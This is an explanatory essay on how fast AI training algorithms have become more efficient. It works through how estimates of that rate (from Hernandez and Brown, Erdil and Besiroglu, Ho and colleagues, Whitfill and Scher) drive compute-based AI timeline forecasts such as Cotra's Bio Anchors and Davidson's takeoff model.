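# How fast AI algorithms improve, and why compute-based AI timelines depend on it

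## How the rate of algorithmic progress sets the date in a compute-based forecast

Modern AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. Developers set those numbers through training, in which a computer repeatedly runs the network on a large body of data, measures the errors, and adjusts the numbers to reduce them. Researchers count this work in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. A model's training compute is the total number of operations used to train it. GPT-3, the OpenAI language model that led the field in 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP to train.

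To make a compute-based forecast, a forecaster estimates how much training compute advanced AI would need, projects how much developers will be able to afford each year, and finds the first year in which they can afford enough. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) traces this approach to Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who started from the number of operations per second that a human brain performs. In 1988, Moravec predicted that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can) would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Around 2000, Kurzweil and Legg each predicted the late 2020s.

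Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance, as researchers find better network designs, training procedures and data. Researchers often give its speed as a halving time, the time it takes for that compute to fall by half. With a halving time of *h* months, the compute needed falls by a factor of 2^(12/*h*) each year. A halving time of 16 months is therefore 1.68× a year, and 3× a year is a halving time of about seven and a half months.

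Forecasters account for algorithmic progress by using effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained since some reference date. Doubling efficiency therefore counts as much as doubling training compute. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, defines effective compute as the physical FLOP that developers would need for the same performance if algorithms had not improved. For example, Tom Davidson's 2023 report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy suggests that one FLOP spent with 2025 software might be worth ten spent with 2020 software.

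### The arithmetic

Effective compute grows for three reasons. Developers spend more on training, each dollar buys more operations, and each operation achieves more. Call the yearly growth factors *s* for spending, *p* for hardware price-performance and *a* for algorithms. Effective compute then grows by *s* × *p* × *a* a year. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, and if growth stays constant the wait is a simple division:

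years to wait = log₁₀(required FLOP ÷ current FLOP) ÷ (log₁₀ *s* + log₁₀ *p* + log₁₀ *a*)

The numerator is the distance still to cover, in orders of magnitude (factors of ten), and the denominator is the number of orders of magnitude covered each year. Algorithmic progress is one of three terms in the denominator, and it counts as much as the other two even though it is much harder to observe. Anyone can look up the price of a chip, but somebody has to estimate how much computation last year's best model would need with this year's methods.

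### Bio Anchors and its algorithmic term

The best-known compute-based forecast is Ajeya Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines*, usually called Bio Anchors, which she released in 2020 as a researcher at Open Philanthropy. Cotra wanted to predict when transformative AI would arrive, meaning AI with an impact at least as profound as that of the Industrial Revolution. According to a 2022 summary by Epoch AI, she asked how much compute it would take to train such a system with 2020 algorithms, and then when a developer could afford it.

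Cotra derived six estimates of the requirement from the human brain, which she took as proof that general intelligence is possible. The lifetime anchor is the computation a brain performs between birth and age 32. The evolution anchor is the computation performed by all nervous systems since the first neurons. Three anchors are based on a neural network that runs on about as much computation as a brain, and they differ in how much experience the network needs to go through before a change can be judged better or worse: seconds to minutes, up to days, or up to decades. The genome anchor assumes a network with about as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes. Cotra spread 90% of her probability over the six estimates and kept 10% for the possibility that all of them were too low.

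She then let each requirement fall over time, with a halving time and a ceiling on total gains that depended on the anchor.

| Anchor | Weight | Median requirement, 2020 algorithms (FLOP) | Halving time | Ceiling on total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% | 10²⁸ | 3.5 years | about 100× |
| Neural network, short horizon | 15% | 10³¹ | 3 years | about 100× |
| Genome | 10% | 3 × 10³³ | 3 years | about 1,000× |
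| Neural network, medium horizon | 30% | 3 × 10³⁴ | 2 years | about 1,000× |
| Neural network, long horizon | 20% | 10³⁸ | 2 years | about 10,000× |
| Evolution | 10% | 10⁴¹ | 2 years | about 100,000× |

These halving times amount to yearly factors between 1.2× and 1.4×. Cotra's main evidence suggested faster progress. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown had found a halving time of about 16 months for image classifiers, and a colleague's reading of an older survey of six fields of computing suggested 13 to 36 months. Cotra lengthened these figures for two reasons, which Scott Alexander (2026) quotes in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. First, an image-classification benchmark is narrow and well defined, and large groups of researchers can work directly on improving the score. Nobody has trained a transformative model, so researchers would have to improve its efficiency indirectly, by working on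 proxies. Second, a transformative model might need progress on several partly separate problems at once, such as vision, language and motor control.

Both reasons are sensible, but neither is quantified. Cotra acknowledged that there was "massive room for judgment" in how far to lengthen the halving time, and that some readers would prefer to shorten it. She also wrote that, of the four main components of her model, she had spent the least time on this one. She had put most of her effort into the requirement, as *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* also noted in 2022.

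### What the rate does to the date

The distance from GPT-3 to the medium-horizon anchor is roughly 12 orders of magnitude. If physical compute (spending times price-performance) grows at a constant 2.77× a year and algorithms improve at a constant 1.3×, a typical value for Cotra, then effective compute grows 3.6× a year, or 0.56 orders of magnitude, and closing the gap takes about 22 years. With the 16-month halving time that Cotra started from, which is 1.68× a year, it takes about 18 years. With 3× a year, the rate that Anson Ho and colleagues later estimated for language models, it takes about 13. In this example, the judgment call about narrow benchmarks adds about four years to the forecast, and using the rate for image classifiers instead of the one for language models adds another five.

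In Cotra's actual model, spending on the largest training run rises rapidly to about a billion dollars by 2025, then doubles every two years until it reaches 1% of the largest economy's GDP. The price of computation halves every two and a half years, levelling off after a millionfold fall. Together, these rates of doubling and halving increase physical compute by only about 1.9× a year, well below the 2.77× in the example. This helps explain why her median was around 2050 rather than in the early 2040s.

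Epoch AI has also projected the growth of physical compute alone, without algorithmic progress. In that projection, the largest training run passes the median of the lowest anchor around 2030, the medians of three of the six anchors by 2050, and all six only by 2080. Compute growth slows from about 3.6× a year in the late 2020s to about 1.9× a year in the 2050s. As it slows, algorithmic progress has to close more of the remaining gap.

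Discussions of Cotra's algorithmic rate tend to overlook her ceilings on total algorithmic progress, which also affect the date. At 1.3× a year, 22 years of progress make training about 290 times more efficient, which is within the thousandfold limit on the medium-horizon anchor. At 3× a year, progress reaches that limit after little more than six years. Physical compute, growing at 2.77× a year, would still take 20 years from the start to cover the other nine orders of magnitude. Correcting the rate in 2020 but keeping the ceiling would therefore have moved the date in this example by little more than a year. The 13-year figure requires the faster rate to continue past that limit.

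If a forecaster sets the compute requirement ten times too high, the forecast date is too late by the time effective compute takes to grow tenfold. At 3.6× a year, that is 1.8 years, whether the gap between current effective compute and the requirement is 5 orders of magnitude or 15. An error in the growth rate, however, compounds every year. A forecaster who assumes 1.3× a year when the true rate is 3× underestimates effective compute by a factor of 2.3 after one year and by a factor of more than 4,000 after ten. The resulting error in the date grows in proportion to the gap.

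That comparison somewhat understates how much the requirement matters, because nobody knows it to within a factor of ten. Cotra's full distribution covers more than 20 orders of magnitude. A forecaster who keeps all of her growth rates but lowers the requirement far enough can also reach a median near 2030. The other growth rates can move the date by a comparable amount. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* took the growth rates that skilled forecasters had given in a 2022 tournament and ran them through Cotra's model, with her requirement unchanged. Those forecasters expected faster algorithmic progress than Cotra did, with a halving time of about 1.6 years, but so little growth in spending that the median moved from 2050 to around 2090.

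### Checking the inputs against what happened

Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023) keeps the three factors of Bio Anchors (the compute requirement, algorithmic progress and larger training runs). It adds a feedback loop in which partly capable AI attracts investment and takes over some of the research, which speeds up both hardware and algorithms. According to Alexander, this moved the median date from 2053 to 2043.

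In February 2025, John Crox compared the inputs of these models with Epoch's newer data. In the version Alexander reproduces, Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6× a year, while Epoch's figures come to 10.7×. Their estimates of spending and the price of computation were close, but they left out the lengthening of training runs, which adds to physical growth. Measured in orders of magnitude, about three quarters of the shortfall came from algorithmic progress, which they put at 1.3× a year and Epoch put at 3×. At 10.7× a year, the example's gap of 12 orders of magnitude would close in a little under 12 years, putting the crossing around 2032.

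Alexander reports that Davidson's model gives 2030 when Crox enters Epoch's numbers, and concludes that the estimate of algorithmic progress caused most of the error in Bio Anchors. He writes that correcting that one input would have brought Bio Anchors very close to the dates forecasters now favour. Cotra had relied on a study of an easy task, where researchers had already found most of the efficiency gains, while progress at the frontier was faster.

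The growth rates matter less in Crox's own calculation. He raised the model's growth of effective compute, by his reckoning from about 2.5× to about 12× a year, and this alone moved full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034. He also cut the compute requirement from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² effective FLOP, because he judged that the AI systems of late 2024 could already do something like 2.5% of the work of AI research and inferred that full automation was nearer than Davidson had thought. That change alone moved the date to 2032. The forecast of about 2030 combines both changes with an allowance for slower growth as costs rise.

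So in Davidson's model, cutting the requirement by almost four orders of magnitude moved the date slightly more than increasing the growth rate nearly fivefold. This is consistent with the arithmetic above, since at 2.5× a year each order of magnitude takes two and a half years. Alexander is right that the algorithmic term was the worst of Cotra's growth estimates. The further claim, that correcting it would nearly have corrected the forecast, requires relaxing Cotra's ceilings, and Crox's rerun supports it less than the date of 2030 alone suggests. The 3× is also a disputed estimate, whereas developers' spending and hardware can be checked against records.

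### Objections to the model and to its defence

Some critics saw the weakness early. The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that Bio Anchors depended essentially on the assumption that Moore's law, the long-running fall in the cost of computation, would continue. Given enough decades of cheaper chips, even an absurdly large requirement becomes affordable. He added that the algorithmic forecast rested on one paper about image classifiers, and that Cotra had put her time into the wrong things. Alexander replies that continued hardware progress is one background assumption among many, and that the model is still informative once a reader accepts it. He concedes, though, that an elaborate model can depend on one or two numbers. The algorithmic forecast, which was Nostalgebraist's secondary example, turned out to be the important one.

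Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, argued that Cotra's forecast was overconfident because it gave the compute requirement a wide probability distribution but entered the price of computation and algorithmic efficiency as "static singular values". Her model gave only about an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030. In the 12-order example, raising the algorithmic factor from 1.2× to 3× shortens the wait from 23 years to 13, a range that a single value hides. Alexander accepts this criticism and adds that distributions would have allowed a formal test of which inputs mattered most. Cotra did let readers change the inputs, but this mainly helps those who already suspect which input matters.

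In the discussion of Alexander's essay, one critic suggested that Cotra may have started with a date in mind. Had she entered a faster algorithmic rate, the critic suspected, she would have found reasons to adjust other inputs until the forecast again sounded reasonable to the people around her, without intending to deceive anyone. Alexander replied that she had little freedom on the algorithmic rate, since she knew of only one study in a usable form, and that even rounding its result the other way would have left the forecast too late. The worked example supports his second point, because the unadjusted 16-month figure still gives 18 years. But the critic's suspicion was about the other inputs. When Cotra shortened her median to 2040 in 2022, she listed about five changes, none of them a plain increase in the algorithmic rate. This shows that she had room to adjust the forecast in other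 ways, but it is little evidence of her motive, and the critic admitted that the idea is very hard to test.

Alexander's partial defence also drew a reply on behalf of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI who had rejected Cotra's whole method. Yudkowsky distrusted the anchors and expected some new paradigm to overtake the calculation. Alexander had answered that the extreme anchors cancel out, and that the most plausible one alone gives nearly the same date. The critic replied that multiplying rough guesses works when each is off by a factor of two or so, but not when a guess has no connection to the answer. An anchor that consists mostly of the nervous systems of nematode worms seemed to be such a guess, and the critic asked why anyone should trust the middle anchors if the same procedure produced that one. This is a fair objection to Cotra's estimate of the compute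 required, but it doesn't affect the comparison of growth rates.

The critic also pointed out that since 2024 developers have obtained large gains by letting models compute for longer while they answer, and estimated that GPT-5 used at most about ten times GPT-4's training compute, whereas earlier generations had increased it a hundredfold. If so, some of the recent speed of progress comes from a source that Bio Anchors did not include. Alexander thinks the change is too small to matter across twelve orders of magnitude. If he is wrong, a corrected model could give an accurate date partly by accident.

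Alexander remarks that the rerun date of 2030 matches current opinion among forecasters, but agreement between two forecasts is weak evidence when both come from similar reasoning. Davidson's model and Epoch's later ones inherit the method of Bio Anchors, and several of them share Epoch's growth figures. AGI has not arrived yet, so no forecast of its date has been tested against the outcome. Forecasters also can't infer from the date which of Cotra's inputs was wrong, because a faster algorithmic rate, a lower compute requirement or a mixture of the two can all produce 2030. Checking the algorithmic rate requires measuring directly how much compute past models needed to reach the same performance.

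## How the rate was estimated from past vision and language models

The most direct way to measure the algorithmic rate is to take a score that an old model achieved, train newer designs until they match it, and compare how many operations each took to train. Hernandez and Brown (2020) did this for image classifiers at OpenAI in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. Later researchers wanted to cover more models than was practical to retrain, so they fitted formulas to published results, first for vision and then for language.

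### Retraining later classifiers to AlexNet's accuracy

Hernandez and Brown used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Their target was the accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the current wave of interest in neural networks. When they retrained AlexNet, its five best guesses included the right label for 79.1% of test images. They then counted the operations that each of about fifteen popular later designs needed to reach the same score, mostly using open-source versions with the suggested settings.

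The count is the product of operations per image, images per pass through the training set, and passes. AlexNet took 90 passes at 0.77 billion operations per image. EfficientNet-b0, a 2019 design whose developers supplied the figures, took 4 passes at 0.39 billion. With about 22 times fewer passes and half the work per pass, it used 44× less compute. Hernandez and Brown report this as a halving time of 16 months, the figure Cotra later started from. The 44× figure tracks the design that needed the least compute at each date. Some newer networks, such as VGG-11, needed more compute than AlexNet to reach AlexNet's accuracy, because their developers had built them to reach higher scores.

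Small choices in the training recipe affect the result. Many of the newer designs first matched AlexNet on the 31st pass, when the standard recipe cuts the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the network). Hernandez and Brown smoothed out these cuts for every network except AlexNet. This often made a design look two to four times more efficient. AlexNet's run was also longer than necessary. It reached 78.8% after 62 passes and gained only 0.3 points in the other 28. If it had stopped at 62, the efficiency gain would have been 30×, and the halving time about 18 months.

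Other tasks gave faster rates. In English-to-French translation, a 2017 transformer (the network design behind today's language models) matched a 2014 system's performance using 61× less compute, a halving time of about 6 months. The Go program AlphaZero needed 8× less compute than its predecessor from a year earlier, though a single research group made that gain. So even in 2020, the evidence for a 16-month halving time came from one kind of task, and the few data points from other tasks suggested faster progress.

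Hernandez and Brown thought their method understated progress for a more basic reason, which was that it starts counting only once some model has reached the target. AlexNet reached an accuracy that no earlier system had. Matching it with the methods of 2011 might have taken an enormous amount of compute, but the 44× includes none of that gain. Including it requires an estimate of what an old method would have achieved with far more compute than anyone gave it. They suggested making that estimate with scaling laws, formulas that predict a model's error from its size, data or compute.

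### Fitting a formula to published results

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, took up that idea. They used the published results of 124 ImageNet models and trained none themselves. For each model they recorded the year, the accuracy (here the share of images for which the model's first guess is right), the number of training images and an estimate of training compute, which most papers don't report. They left out re-implementations of old models and designs that came from automated search, such as EfficientNet.

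Their formula has one term for effective compute and one for effective data, both in logarithms:

*C* = α₁ + α_Year × (year − 2012) + α_compute × ln(compute)

*D* = β₁ + β_Year × (year − 2012) + β_data × ln(data)

The predicted accuracy is σ(*C*) × σ(*D*), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Because the two parts are multiplied, a shortage of either compute or data limits accuracy. Compute and data are measured as multiples of what AlexNet used, so for AlexNet only α₁ and β₁ remain in the formula. The fitted values predict an accuracy of 61%, close to AlexNet's actual score of about 63%.

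The halving time comes from asking how long a developer would have to wait for better algorithms to make up for half the compute. Halving compute lowers *C* by α_compute × ln 2. Waiting *t* years raises it by α_Year × *t*. The two cancel when

*t* = ln 2 × α_compute / α_Year

The best estimates of the two coefficients are 0.154 and 0.159, which gives 0.67 years, or about 8 months. To see how much this depended on the particular models in the dataset, Erdil and Besiroglu refitted the formula to many random resamples of the data. The average was about 9 months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months. Nine months is equivalent to about 2.5× per year, and the interval to about 1.4× to 10× per year. The year coefficient for data, β_Year, was close to zero, so in this dataset newer algorithms mostly saved compute and did little to reduce the number of images needed.

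"Algorithmic progress" here means any improvement over time that remains after the formula accounts for compute and the number of images. The formula includes no direct measure of the algorithms themselves.

They also asked how much of the rise in accuracy came from algorithms and how much from scale. The answer depends on the order of the changes. Suppose an old model scores 60%, new algorithms alone would bring it to 70%, extra compute alone to 75%, and both together to 80%. Algorithms add 10 points if they come first and 5 if they come last. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, averages over every possible order, so algorithms get 7.5 of the 20 points and compute gets 12.5. Adding data as a third factor gives six orders to average.

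By this measure, algorithms account for 25% to 70% of the gains between well-known pairs of models, and compute for roughly 30% to 55%. Algorithms contributed 65% of the improvement from AlexNet to ResNet-50, a 2015 design, but only 25% of the later improvement from ResNeXt-101 to BiT-L, which was also trained on much more data. In *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) round the overall split to 45% compute, 45% algorithms and 10% data.

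### How the rate depends on the accuracy threshold

Erdil and Besiroglu could also use their fitted formula to calculate what a study like OpenAI's would find with a different target. The last column gives their halving times as yearly factors.

| Accuracy to match | Halving time (months) | Fall in compute needed per year |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7.72 | 2.9× |
| 70% | 7.46 | 3.0× |
| 80% | 6.71 | 3.5× |
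| 84% | 5.35 | 4.7× |
| 88% | 0.67 | about 250,000× |

The last row reflects a ceiling in the formula, not a believable rate of progress. With the fitted values, 2012 algorithms trained on AlexNet's 1.28 million images could not get past about 86% accuracy, however much compute a developer used. Near that ceiling, a slight improvement in algorithms is worth a huge amount of compute, and no amount of compute would get the old algorithms to a target above it.

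This matters for forecasts because no existing model has reached transformative AI. Cotra assumed slower progress toward such a target than toward a narrow benchmark, but measured progress in the table tends to be faster on harder targets. The table is weak evidence for any particular number, though, because the steepest part of the pattern depends on where the formula happens to put its ceiling.

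AlexNet's low accuracy can't fully explain why Hernandez and Brown found a halving time as long as 16 months, though Erdil and Besiroglu give it as one reason. Erdil and Besiroglu's own formula gives 7.7 months at 60% accuracy, which is slightly below AlexNet's level, and that is less than half as long. Hernandez and Brown also checked a harder target, the accuracy of ResNet-50, and got 17 months. If the easy target were the main reason for the long halving time, the harder one should have given a clearly shorter time.

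Their other explanation is that anyone who retrains AlexNet today uses modern software libraries, so the old model benefits from later improvements and the gap between old and new shrinks. In most cases this shouldn't matter much. A faster library lets a chip do more operations per second, but it doesn't reduce the number of operations, which is what Hernandez and Brown counted and what Erdil and Besiroglu estimated for models whose design and number of passes they knew. It would affect only the models whose compute they inferred from training time, often by assuming that chips ran at 30% of their top speed. A more convincing version of the argument, in the earlier paper, is that the retrained AlexNet probably began from better starting values than the original, which can reduce the number of operations needed. The two results may also be consistent, since 16 months lies well inside the interval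 of 4 to 25 months.

### Language models from 2012 to 2023

The estimate forecasters now use most comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which applied the same approach to text. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Its loss is low when it gives high probability to the tokens that follow. The researchers collected results for more than 400 models on three standard test sets, two made from Wikipedia articles and one called Penn Treebank. About 231 of the models had enough information to use.

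They started from a scaling law that Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues had published in 2022, often called the Chinchilla law. It predicts loss *L* from the number of parameters *N* (the adjustable numbers in the network) and the number of training tokens *D*:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

*E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited size and data, and the other two terms are the penalties for a finite model and a finite dataset. Ho and colleagues let both penalties shrink with time, where *t* is the number of years since a reference date:

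*L* = *E* + (*A*/*N*^α_param) × e^(−α_year × *t*) + (*B*/*D*^β_data) × e^(−β_year × *t*)

A later model thus behaves like an earlier one with more parameters and more data. Its effective number of parameters doubles every *T_N* = ln 2 × α_param/α_year years, and its effective data every *T_D* = ln 2 × β_data/β_year years. Training compute is about 6*ND*, so the growth rates of the two add up, and the doubling time for effective compute is

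*T_C* = 1 / (1/*T_N* + 1/*T_D*)

In the fitted model, α_param is 0.068 and α_year is 0.004, which gives a doubling time of nearly 12 years for parameters. For data, β_data is 0.040 and β_year is 0.036, which gives a doubling time of about 9 months. The combined doubling time is a little under 9 months, so almost all of the progress appears in the data term. That split is unreliable, because neither year coefficient is statistically distinguishable from zero by itself, and in resamples of the dataset a higher estimate for one tended to come with a lower estimate for the other. The evidence that newer models need less compute is much stronger than the evidence about whether they save on parameters or on tokens.

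Across all the resamples, the median doubling time was 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is an improvement of 2.7× a year, with a range of 1.8× to 6.3×. In the earlier example of a gap of 12 orders of magnitude, the wait is about 17 years at the slow end of this range and about 10 at the fast end, with everything else held fixed.

Ho and colleagues checked the result against about 90 variants of the formula. Some variants allowed different rates on different test sets, some allowed progress in only one of the two terms, and some let the exponents change over time. To compare the variants, they left out one model at a time, fitted each variant to the rest, and predicted the missing model. The preferred variant was practically tied for best, and variants with no algorithmic progress predicted clearly worse. The ten best variants gave a median estimate of 7.8 months.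 These results are good evidence that algorithms improved quickly, but comparing variants can't correct a problem that they all share.

The estimates also changed between versions of the paper. In the version for the NeurIPS conference later in 2024, Ho and colleagues give a halving time of 6.1 months for the preferred variant and 7.5 months for a wider set of variants combined, with an interval of 1.7 to 22.5 months. They kept "approximately 8 months" as the headline and said that they distrust the very fast end of the range. A halving time of 7.5 months corresponds to the 3× a year that forecasters quote. The interval runs from about 1.4× to more than 100× a year, which in the same example gives anything from 20 years to under 5.

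A cruder check that doesn't use the formula mostly gives slower progress than the headline estimate. In the conference version, Ho and colleagues looked for later models that matched the loss of two older ones with less compute, and fitted a trend to each group. The compute needed halved every 11.7 months in one group and every 16.6 months in the other, which is progress of about 2.0× and 1.7× a year. The preprint used a partly different set of older models and got halving times from 5.9 to 14.9 months. Ho and colleagues don't rely on these figures, because few models qualify and the answer changes with the older model chosen, as it did for image classifiers.

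### The 22,000× extrapolation

If compute requirements fell by about 3× a year from 2014 to 2023, the total gain was about 22,000×. Physical training compute grew about a millionfold over the same period. Multiplying the two gives a 22-billion-fold increase in effective compute. Measured in orders of magnitude, a little under two thirds of that growth came from physical compute.

No pair of models in the dataset shows a gain of 22,000×, or even of 10,000×. Ho and colleagues note that such a pair would be unlikely, since nobody in 2014 trained a language model with anything like the compute of 2023. The figure therefore depends on the formula holding far outside the range where anyone had tried the old methods. Some innovations help only large models, and others stop helping as models grow. For example, the benefit of the Chinchilla law, which tells developers how to divide compute between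 parameters and data, varies with scale. By the calculation in the conference version, it reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.25 at the scale of GPT-2 and 1.6 at the scale of PaLM, a much larger model. Ho and colleagues therefore warn against concluding that a tiny model with every modern technique could match a large old one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) later compared the 22,000× with experiments on individual innovations.

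The transformer stands out among the innovations in the fit. Its improvement over earlier designs was equivalent to using 7.2× more compute by the preprint's estimate and 9.6× more by the conference version's, or about two years of average algorithmic progress.

Ho and colleagues also used Shapley values to divide up the improvement in predictions. Scaling up models and datasets accounts for 60% to 95% of it, and algorithms for 5% to 40%. The algorithmic share is largest for the oldest pairs of models. In the conference version, it is 44% between a 2012 recurrent network and a 2016 one, and only 5% between a 2018 transformer and GPT-2 in 2019. They think spending on compute grew faster than algorithms improved in those years, and they see no sign that algorithmic progress slowed down. The method also produces part of the contrast, because its formula measures algorithmic progress by elapsed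 time. Two models a year apart can therefore show only a year of algorithmic progress, however much more compute the newer one used. This means the algorithmic share can be low even when algorithms are improving quickly, and forecasts use the rate of improvement.

### Limits of the language-model estimate

The hardest problem is that compute and calendar time rose together. Newer models were usually also bigger, so an improvement could be due to better algorithms or more compute. The fit has to separate the two using exceptions, such as new but small models, and there are few of these from before 2017. Also, because the rate for the data term is the ratio β_year/β_data, a fit that underestimates the benefit of more data will overestimate algorithmic progress. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, adds that developers choose how much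 compute to use partly based on how good their algorithms are, which can bias the ratio in either direction.

Better data also counts as algorithmic progress in this method. The formula includes the number of tokens but not their quality, so a model that learned from cleaner text looks like one with a better algorithm. In one case that Ho and colleagues cite, researchers added Wikipedia and other high-quality text to the training data of a 1.3-billion-parameter model without increasing the total amount. Its perplexity (e^*L*, a standard way to express loss) on a Wikipedia-based test fell from 8.27 to 5.59. A typical year of algorithmic progress lowers perplexity by about 10%, so this one change equaled nearly four years of progress. Much of that gain may be specific to tests made from Wikipedia. Ho and colleagues expect the problem to affect only a small number of models, mostly from around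 the time of GPT-2.

The estimate covers only pre-training, the general first stage of training on large amounts of text. It leaves out later improvements such as better fine-tuning, prompting a model to reason step by step, and combining it with search. These can greatly improve performance on practical tasks, so the estimate omits an important source of progress for forecasters who care about what AI systems can do rather than how well they predict Wikipedia text.

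Finally, the formula assumes a constant rate. Erdil and Besiroglu had made the same assumption for vision because their data were too sparse to estimate a changing rate, and they warned readers not to take it as a finding. Ho and colleagues tested whether the rate had changed once by fitting separate rates before and after a cutoff year, trying each year from 2016 to 2020. Progress was faster after every cutoff, but the difference was large only for 2017. They conclude that there is no strong evidence of a sharp acceleration, but that they could easily have missed a modest one with the data they had.

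## Why newer estimates range from 3× to 60× a year

Whitfill's 2025 objection starts from the fact that Ho and colleagues' 2024 formula gives every model from the same year the same algorithmic quality. In practice, some developers have better algorithms than others, and developers can test their methods in small experiments before deciding how much compute and data to use for a large training run. The size of the run then depends partly on the quality of the developer's algorithms, which outsiders can't observe.

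### When developers choose their own scale

The fitted rate of algorithmic progress depends on how much of the improvement the formula attributes to larger datasets. Suppose one of two labs in the same year has both better algorithms and a larger dataset, perhaps because firms with strong data engineering also tend to know more about algorithms. Its model is better for both reasons, but the formula includes only the difference in datasets, so it attributes the whole advantage to data. This overestimates the benefit of data and therefore underestimates the rate of algorithmic progress.

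For the opposite case, Whitfill imagines that Anthropic has much better algorithms than xAI, so it can release the leading model with a modest dataset while xAI trains on a massive one and still falls behind. If Anthropic only wants to lead, it has no reason to use more data. Extra data then seems to do little when the two labs are compared, so the fit understates the benefit of data and overstates how much of the improvement over the years came from algorithms.

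To see how large the error could be, Whitfill took the real dataset sizes and dates from Ho and colleagues and simulated losses with a known rate of progress, 45% a year. The fit gave 16.5% when labs with better algorithms had larger datasets (a correlation of 0.5) and 93% when they had smaller ones (a correlation of −0.5). These are continuous growth rates, so a true factor of about 1.6× a year appears as 1.2× or 2.5×. Whitfill warns against taking the exact numbers seriously, because they depend on how much he assumed labs differ.

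He also roughly estimates the actual bias. Experiments that vary the amount of data while keeping the algorithm fixed avoid the selection problem, and they give a data exponent of about 0.37, compared with 0.04 in Ho and colleagues' fit. Substituting the larger exponent and changing nothing else makes the growth rate about nine times smaller, so progress in using data would be about 1.1× a year instead of 2.5×.

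Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, since the exponents could differ for many reasons besides selection. Ho and colleagues attribute the gap to the scale of the language models in their dataset. Whitfill's simplified equations also imply that selection can't explain the whole gap. A larger exponent attributes more of the fall in loss to growing datasets and less to algorithms. With an exponent of 0.37, algorithms would have had to get worse over time if datasets grew by more than about 12% a year, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts their growth at about 2.5× a year. The objection is sound, but the ninefold figure is not a reliable estimate of the size of the error.

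A partial remedy is to estimate each developer's average efficiency separately. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) did this for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, using scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. It found that progress shared by all developers cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5 between the first and last parts of this period, or about 3.5× a year. The method accounts for lasting differences between developers, but efficiency also varied among each developer's models. After adjusting for developer and date, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency used compute 41 times as efficiently as models at the 10th.

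The same data also yield much higher estimates. Mertens and colleagues looked for the least compute any model had used to reach a low score, 15% after adjusting for guessing. Over the two and a quarter years from January 2023 to the end of the data, this minimum fell 50× among the major developers, or roughly 6× a year. With small developers included, it fell nearly 8,000×, or roughly 55× a year. Estimates from this one dataset therefore cover almost the whole range from 3× to 60×, depending on whether they measure progress that developers shared or track whichever model was the most efficient at each date.

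### Catch-up progress and the 60× estimate

In MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher estimated 60× a year by tracking the most efficient models. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, studies the risks of advanced AI.) Scher measured catch-up progress, the fall in compute needed to match a capability that some model has already reached. Frontier progress, the contribution of better algorithms to reaching new capabilities, is harder to measure, and Hernandez and Brown's retraining method left it out.

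Scher measured capability with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, and set a threshold at every fifth point. For each threshold, Scher listed the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line to the logarithm of their compute over time. The median slope was 16× a year. A mean that gave more weight to thresholds with better data was 57×, which Scher rounds to 60×. Scher's overall guess, which also takes other studies into account, is 20× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

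The weighted mean depends heavily on the 45-point threshold and would be about 25× without it. At that threshold, compute requirements appeared to fall 30,000× a year, based on six models released within seven months. The trend line starts with xAI's Grok 3. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which also passed the threshold and, by Scher's estimates, used far less compute. Scher acknowledges that algorithms did not improve by an order of magnitude in that week.

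Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, objected that the result depended heavily on Grok 3 and Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model. Their developers were widely thought to have used enormous compute to make up for inefficient algorithms, so later models could easily match them with less. Shah suggested reporting one rate for catching up with such models and another for catching up with GPT, Claude or Gemini. Scher reran the analysis without the two models. The weighted mean was 44×, and the median stayed at 16×. Shah accepted that the original objection was wrong, but still thought the method was too sensitive to choices that should matter little.

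They also discussed the many proprietary models that Scher had to leave out because their developers don't publish training compute. OpenAI's o1, for example, reached Grok 3's level earlier and plausibly used less compute. Including it would have lowered the starting point and made the slope less steep. But Shah expected that missing models would usually make measured progress too slow, since some of them may be the most efficient.

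Scher and Shah also disagreed about inference compute, the computation a model uses when it answers. Newer models often reason at length before answering, so they can reach a given score with less training compute but more computation per question. Scher compared two models from Alibaba's Qwen series, released seven and a half months apart. The newer one did better with about one-eleventh of the training compute, but it wrote about seven times as much text on the index's tests, and running those tests cost about 11 times as much at Scher's preferred prices. Scher thinks the extra cost matters little for catastrophic risks, because a single dangerous task would still be cheap. Shah replied that it does matter for tasks at the edge of what is economically useful today.

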